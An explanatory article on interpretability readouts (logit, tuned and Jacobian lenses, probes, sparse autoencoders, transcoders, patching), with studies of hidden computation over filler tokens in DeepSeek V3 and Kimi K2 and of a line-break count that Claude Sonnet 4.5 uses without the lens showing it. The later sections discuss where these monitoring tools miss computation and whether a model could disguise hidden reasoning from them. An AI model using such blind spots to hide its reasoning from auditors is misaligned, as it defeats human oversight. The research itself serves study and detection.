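# What logit lenses, probes and sparse features can show about where a neural network computes an answer

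## How the readouts work and what "where" can mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which numbers a neural network holds at each step and which operations turn them into an answer. Much of the field relies on readouts, which are procedures that turn a network's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) into something a person can interpret, without changing the network's run. A readout may yield a ranked list of words, a verdict on one property of the input, or a list of active "features". Researchers often use readouts to locate a computation, which means identifying the layer of the network and the word of the text where it took place.

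Location matters because language models do some work that does not appear in their output. To answer "What is the capital of the country where the Taj Mahal stands?" in two words, a model needs an intermediate value, India, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. If a readout shows "India" halfway through the network, an observer can follow the steps. If the readout shows nothing, the network may not have taken that step, or the tool may be unable to detect it. Computation is hidden when it affects the output but does not show up in the observer's readouts, so what counts as hidden depends on which readouts the observer has chosen.

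### Transformers and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each token position, called the residual stream.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for each position it computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, and then adds up what those positions supply in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (replacing every negative number with zero, for example) and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their result to the residual stream. In a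 simplified form of the notation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, use for it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Since layers only add, the vector after the last layer, h(L), is the sum of the original token vector and everything that any layer wrote. A normalisation step rescales it, and a fixed matrix U, the unembedding, turns it into a score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary:

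scores = U · norm(h(L))

The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, equal scores give each token a probability of 50%, and a token that scores d higher than the other has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a value stays there until some layer writes its negative, and often no layer does. The value can therefore remain perfectly readable long after the last layer that used it, which causes much of the trouble with readouts.

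### A network with four coordinates

A made-up network with known contents gives something to check the readouts against. Its residual stream has four coordinates and its vocabulary two tokens, "yes" and "no". The unembedding takes the score of "yes" from the first coordinate and the score of "no" from the second, and both start at zero. The other two coordinates hold stored values a and b. Each is +1 or −1, equally often, and independent of the other. A later layer adds their product to the first coordinate and subtracts it from the second. Leaving normalisation out, the residual stream is

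before the layer: (0, 0, a, b)

after the layer: (ab, −ab, a, b)

When a and b agree, the logit for "yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "no", so "yes" has a probability of 0.88, and when they differ, "no" has that probability instead. The network does nothing else, so we know which layer computes the answer.

### Three meanings of "where"

The statement "the network computes the answer at layer L" can mean that L is the first layer where some readout can extract the answer from the activations. It can mean that a component at L writes the answer into the residual stream. Or it can mean that later layers depend on the answer at L, so that changing it there would change the output.

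In the four-coordinate network, the answer becomes linearly decodable exactly where a layer writes it. The output depends on the stored values a and b before the multiplying layer, and on the first two coordinates after it. After that layer, a and b can still be read without error, but overwriting them doesn't change the output.

In trained networks, the layer where information is easiest to read can be far from the layer where it has an effect. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer language model from Meta, play both sides of 28 research-planning conversations between people at four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor. No speaker stated a credential. Using the activations just before the model's next turn, a linear classifier identified the partner's level most accurately at layer 8, where it was right 79 percent of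 the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. By layer 40 it did little better than chance. To find where the information had an effect, the researchers took pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise, added the difference in activations at a chosen layer, and measured how much of it reached the last layer. On a scale where 1 means complete transmission, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36.

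Part of that rise is an artifact of the measure, because a change made at the last layer scores 1 whatever the network does. The last-layer measurement also used a classifier at a depth where expertise is barely decodable. The effect on the output is better evidence. Changes at late layers replaced about one in three of the five most probable next tokens, while changes at layer 8 replaced almost none. These results come from only one model and a small synthetic corpus.

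The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, the positions containing objects influenced the predicted count, although a linear classifier could barely extract the count from them. In the final layers, the count was easy to extract at those positions, but swapping the activations there no longer changed the prediction. Huang and Chang propose that attention has by then stopped passing information from these positions to the position where the network reads out its answer.

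*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines even smaller networks, with two layers and one attention head per layer. The nesting depth of the brackets was decodable early, yet removing the directions that carried it had almost no effect. A single attention link carried the identity of the bracket on top of the stack, the one that has to close next, and cutting that link made performance collapse.

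### The logit lens

The first of the lenses dates from 2020. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, was working with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model whose largest version has 48 layers, 1,600 coordinates and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and applied its unembedding to intermediate layers as if each were the last:

scores at layer ℓ = U · norm(h(ℓ))

Early layers often gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. The guesses then moved towards the final prediction, frequently getting close well before the last layer. In one exception, a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and the second "plasma" became the top token only in the very last layers, although the input already contained the full phrase.

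*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the final vector as h(ℓ) plus everything that later layers add, and the logit lens as setting those additions to zero. This gives a meaningful result only if layer ℓ already uses the same directions for the same tokens as the last layer. The original post gave two reasons why it might. A layer that adds to its input tends to keep the same coordinate system, and a common training penalty on large weights spreads the computation over many small steps. The post also described a network that could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but whose layers each first rotated the vector in some arbitrary way, which would make the lens produce meaningless output.

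Real models fall in between. Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and the small OPT model, two open language models, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo, the lens favoured some tokens over others regardless of the text, by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. The same measure of bias between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model is 0.0068 bits.

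In the four-coordinate network the coordinates never change, so this kind of failure cannot occur. Before the multiplying layer, the lens still reads zero for both "yes" and "no", so it gives 50/50 on every input. After the layer, it gives the network's own output.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy for drifting coordinates was to fit a correction for each layer, a matrix A(ℓ) and a constant vector c(ℓ):

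scores at layer ℓ = U · norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + c(ℓ))

Training adjusts A and c to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The tuned lens predicts the final output much better than the logit lens at nearly every depth, and with far less bias.

The tuned lens is trained to predict the network's final output, which is a weakness when the goal is to locate a computation. It shows what an observer could predict about that output from layer ℓ, which may be more than the network has worked out by then. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found this when they compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One prompt has the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate value Mars. From 38 percent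 of the way through the network, the tuned lens ranked "red" first, and Mars appeared at lower ranks if at all. The logit lens showed Mars and then "red". In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was practically the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant c, which is the same for every input.

The four-coordinate network has no such shortcut, and the tuned lens does not show the answer before the multiplying layer. Applied to (0, 0, a, b), a matrix and a constant can only give "yes" a lead of the form α + βa + γb, for some α, β and γ. The true lead is 2ab. Because ab averages to zero and is uncorrelated with a and with b, the slope of the training loss is zero in every direction at α = β = γ = 0. The loss is convex, so that point is its minimum. The trained lens therefore gives 50/50, leaving a divergence of about 0.33 nats that no correction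 of this form can remove. After the multiplying layer, no correction is needed, and the lens shows the answer.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built their own lens on a different idea: instead of fitting the final output, measure how a change at layer ℓ would affect it. A small nudge to the residual stream at position t shifts the final vector at position t and at every later position t′. To first order the shift is the nudge multiplied by a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian. The lens uses the average of these matrices over prompts, over positions t, and over all later positions t′ ≥ t:

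J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

scores at layer ℓ = U · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))

The standard version averages over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the top tokens are those that the activation would make the model more likely to produce now or later, on average over many contexts. The lens can therefore show a word that the model is not about to write.

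The purpose of averaging over prompts is to separate a general disposition to say a word from the particular use that one context makes of it. But the average also discards some things. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that for any direction v of unit length

|J v| = (average size of v's effect) × (consistency over later positions) × (consistency over contexts)

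where both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. A direction that pushes the output one way in one context and the opposite way in another can have large effects everywhere and still vanish from the lens. Their illustration is the announcement "today is opposite day", after which every statement needs a different treatment. A direction whose effect flips from token to token cancels in the same manner. Size in the ordinary sense does not help either: they prove that a direction the lens favours may account for arbitrarily much or arbitrarily little of the variation in the activations.

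In the four-coordinate network, the effects cancel completely. Before the multiplying layer, increasing a by a small amount δ changes the score of "yes" by bδ and that of "no" by −bδ. Since b is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half, the average change in each score is zero. The same holds for changes to b. Only each coordinate's direct contribution to itself remains, so J is the identity and the Jacobian lens gives the same 50/50 readout as the logit lens. (The network moves nothing between positions, so including later positions only shrinks J and leaves the zeros at zero.) The cancellation comes from the averaging, not from the first-order approximation. A single input's own Jacobian would give "yes" the score 2ab, which has the correct sign but twice the correct size.

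All three lenses also express their results only in the model's vocabulary, one token at a time. A concept whose name takes several tokens appears in fragments, if at all. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' transcripts, an act of blackmail shows up as "black".

### Probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity y from activations, using examples where they know y. The usual form is linear,

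predicted y = g(W h(ℓ) + b₀)

where g is the identity for numbers and softmax for categories. Unlike a lens, a probe needs no help from the vocabulary, but someone has to decide in advance what to look for. It assumes that the quantity lies along fixed directions in the activations. Success shows that the information is present in that form, and nothing about whether the network uses it.

In the four-coordinate network, a linear probe recovers a exactly with a weight of 1 on the third coordinate, and b exactly with a weight of 1 on the fourth, both before and after the multiplying layer. Before that layer, linear regression of the product ab on a and b returns the constant zero and explains none of the variance, because ab is uncorrelated with both. A linear classifier that predicts ab = 1 when w₀ + w₁a + w₂b is positive cannot get all four inputs right either. The expression would have to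 be positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and adding those two cases gives 2w₀ > 0. It would also have to be negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which gives 2w₀ < 0. The classifier can get three of the four inputs right by predicting ab = 1 only for (1, 1).

On the same activations, one linear method scores zero and another scores 75 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. A researcher who saw only the second score might report that the answer is partly present in these activations, although the network doesn't compute it until the next layer.

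More powerful probes make this worse. For values of ±1, the product equals |a + b| − 1, which a probe with two hidden units can compute. Such a probe would reach 100 percent accuracy before the multiplying layer because it would do the multiplication itself. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is encoded in a representation from one that is merely computable from it, and recommend the simplest probe that works. They also describe a standard control for how much of a probe's success comes from its own flexibility. The same probe is trained on random labels, and that accuracy is subtracted from its accuracy on the real labels.

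### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder does without a chosen quantity. It is a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the residual stream has coordinates, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few of them:

h = (sum of zᵢ dᵢ) + constant + error

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and its strength zᵢ comes from a linear function of h followed by a nonlinearity that sets most strengths to zero. Training minimises the squared length of the error plus λ times the sum of the strengths. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The method assumes that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions. Someone who looks only at the features will miss whatever is in the error term. Different dictionaries can also reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

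Two different dictionaries can reconstruct the state (0, 0, a, b) exactly. Suppose every feature direction has length one, as is usual. The first dictionary has a feature for each stored value: a = +1, a = −1, b = +1 and b = −1. On any input, two of these are active with strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. The second has a feature for each of the four combinations of a and b. Only one is active on any input, with strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours the second dictionary. Two of its features, "both +1" and "both −1", occur only on inputs where the network later answers "yes". Someone who named features by the outputs that accompany them would label these two "yes", even though they appear before the layer that computes the answer.

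A transcoder is a dictionary of the same kind with a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained it to take the input x of a feed-forward block and reproduce the block's output, minimising

|feed-forward(x) − transcoder(x)|² + λ · (sum of feature strengths)

A transcoder describes what a block does to a vector, while an autoencoder describes what the vector contains, so a transcoder is the more natural tool for finding where a network writes something. When two transcoder features are at the same position in different layers, the earlier feature's direct influence on the later one is its own strength times a fixed number set by the weights alone.

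Two features are enough to reproduce the multiplying layer's outputs exactly. One is active only for (1, 1) and the other only for (−1, −1). The score of "yes" starts at −1 and the score of "no" at +1, and each feature, when active, adds 2 to "yes" and subtracts 2 from "no". This description gives the right location, but it describes a layer that checks for two patterns, while the actual layer multiplies.

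In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to the output of its own layer and of every later layer. Researchers use these features to draw attribution graphs, which show which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. The graph takes the attention weights from the original run as given, so it does not explain what produced them. It also includes the error terms, which make it reproduce the network's activations on that prompt exactly. Barez and colleagues report that when the transcoder's output fully replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model, without these terms, the top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

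### Interventions

An intervention changes the run. Researchers remove an activation, alter it, or transplant it from a run on another input, and see whether the output changes. In the common form called activation patching,

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the replaced activation)

where M is some measure of the output, such as the lead of one token over another. The assumption lies in the choice of replacement. In the four-coordinate network, take the input (1, 1), where "yes" leads by 2. Before the multiplying layer, replacing a with −1 from another input turns the lead into −2, an effect of 4. Replacing a with zero, its average, gives a lead of 0 and an effect of 2. Zero is a value that this network never holds, and 50/50 is an output it never gives, so the smaller number describes the network in a state outside its normal range. After the layer, neither replacement has any effect.

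Transplanting the whole vector is less informative about location. The output changes by the same amount whether the transplant is made before the layer, when the vector holds a and b, or after it, when the vector also holds the answer. In a real transformer, other positions also hold relevant information, so the layer at which such a transplant starts or stops working can reveal more about location.

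Readouts can supply the directions for interventions. To test whether a probe's direction w matters, researchers subtract from the activation h the part that lies along w, leaving h − (h·w / |w|²) w, and run the rest of the network. Gurnee and colleagues instead swap two concepts. They express the activation in terms of the Jacobian-lens directions of two tokens, exchange the two amounts, and leave everything at right angles to those directions unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had picked a sport without naming it and the lens showed "Soccer", swapping in "Rugby" made the model report rugby. A successful swap is strong evidence that later layers use the swapped directions.

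A failed intervention is weaker evidence, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or another route to the answer may take over. The intervention itself may also be defective, as in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of the reasoning that a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, writes out before its answer. The researchers pushed activations at layer 20 in the direction that most increased a probe's preference for a given answer. As a check, they applied the same push towards a different candidate right where the model states its answer. This changed the answer in none of 400 cases, so they declared the whole steering experiment uninterpretable. In a second experiment, they replaced the full layer-20 vector shortly before the model mentioned one candidate with the vector from before its mention of another. The next mention often changed, but the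 eventual answer changed in 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without any intervention. They did not count this as proof that the answer was independent of the vector, because they had not fixed in advance how small an effect would count as none.

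## Filler tokens in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2: hidden steps that a logit lens recovers

Filler tokens are tokens without content, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and its answer. If a language model answers more accurately with the dots than without them, it may be doing computation at those positions that the text doesn't show. An observer with access to the activations can look for that computation in the residual stream at each dot. In experiments on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, a plain logit lens recovered many of the hidden steps, and transplants showed that the recovered values influence the answer. These results are some of the strongest evidence in favour of readouts.

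### Small networks trained on dots

In 2023, experiments gave little sign that language models could use filler tokens. Tamera Lanham found no benefit for Claude, and Kshitij Sachan's post *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, written at Redwood Research, reported none for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. These results could mean that transformers cannot use filler tokens, or only that these models had not learned to.

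Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers can learn to use filler tokens for computation. They trained a small network with 4 layers and 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the task is to decide whether any three of them sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

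Dots can help here because a single layer of attention compares inputs in pairs, while the puzzle is about triples. Each dot can add up one pair in one layer and look for a matching third string in the next. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found a match. On lists of 12 strings, networks with dots reached 100 percent accuracy, while networks without them reached 66 percent, close to guessing, despite training for five times as many steps. On lists of six, networks could learn the puzzle with or without dots.

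Pfau and colleagues checked whether the dots held information relevant to the answer by freezing a trained network except for its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98 percent with about 60 percent of the dots. For a network trained on an easier version of the task, which could be solved without filler, 2 percent of the dots were enough.

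The networks learned to use the dots when half of the training examples had the sums of the pairs in place of the dots. Networks that saw only dots stayed at about 71 percent on lists of 14, no better than without filler. Training on written steps that depended on the results of earlier steps didn't teach networks to use the dots either. Dots add positions to a network but no layers, so they suit work that can be done in parallel.

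Since the training data spelled out the steps half of the time, the dots might hide the same steps. Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a network of the same size on lists of seven and applied the logit lens at the dots. In the first two layers, the top tokens were mostly numbers from the input and from intermediate calculations. Dots began to appear at layer 3 and dominated at layer 4, the last, often with a number in second place. Bharadwaj then changed the decoding so that wherever a dot ranked first, the network wrote the highest-ranked token other than a dot. The output became readable steps, and the final answers were no less accurate.

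This is weaker evidence than it looks. A language model continues from what it has already written, so after the first substitution the network was no longer continuing from dots alone. The substitution may have prompted it to write out steps, as it had learned to do from half of its training data. The comparison also scored only the final answers, not the steps. It is also unclear whether the dots helped this network compute the answer. Pfau and colleagues' networks did not need dots for lists of six, and they failed to learn to use dots when trained on the dependent kind of steps, which is the kind in Bharadwaj's training data. The lens readings from the first two layers do not rely on the substitution, but Bharadwaj did not intervene on those layers to test whether the answer depended on them.

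### Large models that benefit without training

Some later models benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, credit the discovery to Ryan Greenblatt, who tested closed models including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On questions that chain three facts together, 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3 …") raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried counting tokens on 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 72 to 82 percent on products of four-digit numbers and from 46 to 57 percent on nested arithmetic. Other models, such as GLM-5, showed no significant gain.

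Nobody outside the companies can read the activations of closed models, so Brauer and colleagues turned to two open ones: DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with a trillion. They wrote four families of questions, each with a known intermediate value:

- One fact plus a number: "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The intermediate value is the age, 35.
- Two facts added together, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The intermediate values are 74 and 6.
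- A letter of an unstated name, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
- A system of equations with nonsense variable names. In one example, bec is 50, cad is twice bec minus 21, and the question asks for twice cad minus 29. The steps are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129, and the value to recover is cad, 79.

In the first three families the model has to recall something. In the equations it computes every intermediate value from numbers in the prompt. The prompts contained five solved examples with filler and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose in every family:

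| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled numbers or letters did worse. Filler placed before the question did not help. Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason in text, also benefited when it wrote the filler itself. Writing 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29 to 46 percent.

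A gain in accuracy does not by itself show that the filler positions hold any part of the calculation. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B, another open model, on multiplication without solved examples, and found that adding counting tokens as filler raised accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 percent. When they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7 percent, even though the filler positions no longer had the information needed to work out the answer. They suggest that the extra tokens may instead help by shifting positions or redistributing attention.

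### What the logit lens showed at the dots

In DeepSeek V3, the filler positions in the middle layers give 5 to 12 percent of their attention to the question. Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaks at 15.8 percent in layer 40. With filler, that share falls to 3 or 4 percent, and the answer position gives 13 percent of its attention to the filler when there are 10 dots and 18 percent when there are 100. Much of the information that the answer position would otherwise take directly from the question thus seems to reach it through the dots.

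Brauer and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position. For the sum of two facts, they recorded how often the highest-scoring number was the first addend, the second addend or the sum. Among the questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with 10 dots, the first addend was most readable at the label "Filler:", just before the dots, where it was the top number at layer 50 in 79 percent of cases. The second was most readable at one of the dots, at layer 51, in 58 percent. The sum appeared in the last layers and was clearest at the answer position, where it was the top number in 88 percent of cases one layer before the end. A Jacobian lens gave the same three places, with accuracies within two percentage points.

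The addends are the more informative part of this result, because one layer before the end the logit lens shows nearly the model's output, which is the sum whenever the answer is correct. When the answer was wrong, the heatmap still showed the addends but not the sum, and Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had retrieved both facts and failed to add them. The sum was almost certain to be missing at the answer position, since a wrong answer is some other number, so the filler positions provide better evidence. In the pooled readings from those positions, the sum was among the top two numbers in 22 percent of DeepSeek V3's correct cases and 2 percent of its wrong ones. Both addends were easier to find in the wrong cases (55 percent against 34), perhaps because the sum no longer competed with them for the top places. On questions about capitals, however, the name was harder to find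 when the model answered wrongly, so the model may have failed to retrieve it in some of those cases.

Brauer and colleagues used the equations to compare filler with written reasoning. Without filler, the successive values appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in earlier layers and the answer in the last layers. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. Work over filler therefore looks more like an ordinary single pass through the layers, copied across many positions, than like a silent chain of thought. The researchers base this conclusion on a visual comparison for one task and do not claim that the underlying algorithms differ.

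### Transplanting the dots

To test whether the model uses these values, the researchers replaced the vectors stored in its key-value cache at the filler positions. For every position and layer, the cache stores a key vector, which helps set how much attention later positions give that position, and a value vector, which contains the information they receive from it. Later positions can receive information from earlier ones only through these vectors, so the replacement changes everything the answer position can take from the filler without changing the question.

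The researchers paired questions that added the same number to different facts. For example, one question might be the atomic number of silicon plus 62, which is 76, and the other the atomic number of carbon plus 62, which is 68. They ran the second question, the donor, and copied its cache at the filler positions into the run of the first, the target. If the computation at the answer position uses information stored at the filler positions, 68 should become more likely even though the prompt is still about silicon.

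Across 500 pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the target's possible next tokens. It became the model's answer in 13 percent of all cases, and in 22 percent of cases where the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target question wrongly. If the transplant had merely disrupted the run, we would not expect it to favour the donor's answer. On the equations, where the filler held a computed value instead of a recalled fact, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The transplant changed the target's answer in 35 percent of cases but produced the donor's answer in only 6 percent.

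The small number of complete swaps limits what one can conclude about how much the filler contributes to the computation. The answer position could still attend to the original question, so it had two conflicting sources. The transplants show that the filler's content affects the answer, but they don't show that the answer depends on the filler alone.

A further experiment tested the positions that the lens had identified. The researchers used sums of two facts with 53 filler positions (50 dots plus the surrounding label tokens). They paired questions that had the same second addend but different first addends. Transplanting all 53 positions raised the donor's answer by 70 places, from rank 88 to rank 18. The logit lens had shown the first addend in more than 15 percent of examples at 12 of these positions. Transplanting only those 12 raised the answer by 65 places, or 93 percent of the full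 effect. Transplanting the other 41 together raised it by 12 places and never produced a complete swap. For the second addend, 16 positions accounted for 85 percent of the effect.

The positions were predicted from the lens and then confirmed by an intervention, which is much stronger support than the lens could provide alone. This support covers positions but not layers, because each transplant replaced the cache at every layer. Layer 50, where the first addend is easiest to read, may not be where the model retrieves it or where the answer position picks it up. On the related task with one fact, attention from the answer position to the filler was already substantial at layer 40. The exact position of a peak is also not very stable. In a copy of DeepSeek V3 with higher-precision weights, the second addend's peak moved four positions later.

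Baherwani and colleagues did transplant one layer at a time, on Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers. The model had to count the variables in a piece of code. Filler made of animal names helped a lot, and Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. Moving the residual-stream vectors of the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90 percent of the difference in accuracy at any of the first 30 layers, 40 percent at layer 60, and nothing from layer 70 on. They conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. However, a transplant at the very start amounts to replacing the words themselves, so the depth at which transplants stop working is the better clue. Later positions can pick up the transplanted content only in layers after the transplant, so they probably read most of what they need from the filler between layers 30 and 70.

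### Decoding without knowing the answer

To use the heatmaps, someone must already know which intermediate value to look for. An auditor usually doesn't, so Brauer and colleagues built a four-stage pipeline that decodes the activations without labels or training.

1. Run the model and save the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the second half of the layers. From each token's probability, subtract its average probability at the same layer and position over all examples. This removes tokens that appear whatever the question, such as formatting. The 30 tokens with the largest remainders go on to the next stage.
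3. Add up each token's remainders over all layers and filler positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens. A value that shows up weakly in many places can then rank as high as one that shows up strongly in a few.
4. Give the list to another language model, the judge, and ask which numbers or concepts the first model was working with. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

In symbols, stages 2 and 3 give each token the score

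score = sum over layers and positions of (P(token) − average P(token))

where P is the logit lens's probability on the example in question. The researchers counted a success if the intermediate value was among the top two candidates. For sums of two facts, both addends had to be there. The table compares the list alone with the better of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions that the model had answered correctly:

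| Task | Model | List alone | With judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

The headline recovery rate of 82 to 94 percent thus includes the judge's contribution, which ranges from almost nothing to 47 points. When the judge received the list from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 1 percent, so it was not guessing from the form of the task. It did have some guidance, because for sums of two facts it was instructed to give two numbers that the model represented internally during a calculation.

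A sample list shows how the judge can find the right numbers even when they are not ranked at the top. The list begins with the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and "93", and has "5" in sixth place and "Np" in seventh. Someone who knows that boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93 can pick out both numbers.

Two controls separated the numbers from this context. When every token except the numbers was removed, Sonnet's success on DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums fell from 82 to 36 percent, about the same as with the list alone. When the names stayed in and random numbers replaced the two correct ones, it fell to 39 percent, and on Kimi K2 from 90 to 28 percent. In that 39 percent of DeepSeek V3's cases, the judge named both addends although neither was on the list, presumably by working them out from the element names. Brauer and colleagues' conclusion that the judge selects candidates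 from the list and does not generate its own is therefore too strong. The result may still be good enough for an auditor, but a number that the judge supplied is not evidence that the model itself held the number 93 at the dots.

The equations avoid this problem because nonsense variable names and random numbers offer no context, and the judge added almost nothing. Without the judge, the target was among the top two numbers on the list in 82 percent of cases. The top five numbers included the target in 95 percent of cases, the next product in 86 percent and the final answer in 65 percent. They included the starting number, which appears explicitly in the prompt, in only 22 percent. The positions therefore seem to hold mainly what the model has worked out, not a copy of the question. When the target did not rank first, the next product usually did. The list gives an auditor the values without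 the operations that connect them, so putting the steps in order takes further work.

Subtracting the average can also remove useful information. When the filler is counting tokens, numbers appear at the same positions in every example, and the subtraction suppresses some numbers that matter to the answer. On one set of two-fact sums, the weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, found both addends within ten guesses in 91 percent of cases without the subtraction and 79 percent with it.

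### How far the result reaches

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values are all numbers or names, because a lens that reads out vocabulary can show these. They limit their conclusions to such tasks and to models with no incentive to hide anything. Their pipeline cannot detect computation in the pattern of attention or in directions that do not affect the unembedding's output. They do not expect a different lens to fix this. The Jacobian lens's close agreement with the logit lens fits that view, since both translate activations into vocabulary and can miss the same things.

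No single token stands for a goal or an intention to deceive. Brauer and colleagues think a capable judge might infer such a goal or intention from related words on the list, but they did not test this. They expect more difficulty with concepts whose words never appear, quantities such as a probability distribution, and filler a model chooses strategically.

One experiment by Baherwani and colleagues tested something closer to a concealed aim. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. The model followed the rule in 44.5 percent of odd cases with filler and 33.5 percent without it, and it was equally accurate on even products in both conditions. The last digits are enough to apply this rule, because a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd. Filler gave no significant gain with two harder rules. The researchers had no access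 to Claude's activations, so they could not check whether a lens would have shown the model applying the rule.

None of these studies trained a model to hide its intermediate values from a lens. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether their pipeline would still work on a model that had learned to disguise its hidden computation as harmless token activity.

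## Claude's line-break count: a number the model uses and the lens does not show

A lens can miss a value that nobody has tried to conceal. One example is the number of characters already on a line, which a language model has to track when it continues text with a fixed line width, such as a printed column or an old email. The model needs this count to break each line in the right place, but its input is a sequence of tokens of different lengths with no page layout. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used this task on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to separate what the Jacobian lens shows from what the model uses.

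### One count, three tasks

Gurnee and colleagues took eleven short passages with regular line breaks and set three tasks on each: continue the passage, state the number of characters in a line, or give only the first letter of that number. All three require the count. The researchers recorded where a two-digit number or a number word appeared among the lens's top three tokens. They then repeated each task while swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for the corresponding numbers in the sixties, at every position. For one passage, the results were:

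| Task | Numbers in the lens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks at about the right column | Same column |
| State the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give its first letter | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Across all eleven passages, the model did each task correctly on nearly every trial. Numbers almost never appeared in the lens while the model continued the text. They appeared most often for the first-letter question, whose answer contains no number but requires a further step on the count. The swap reliably changed the answers to both questions but did not move the line breaks.

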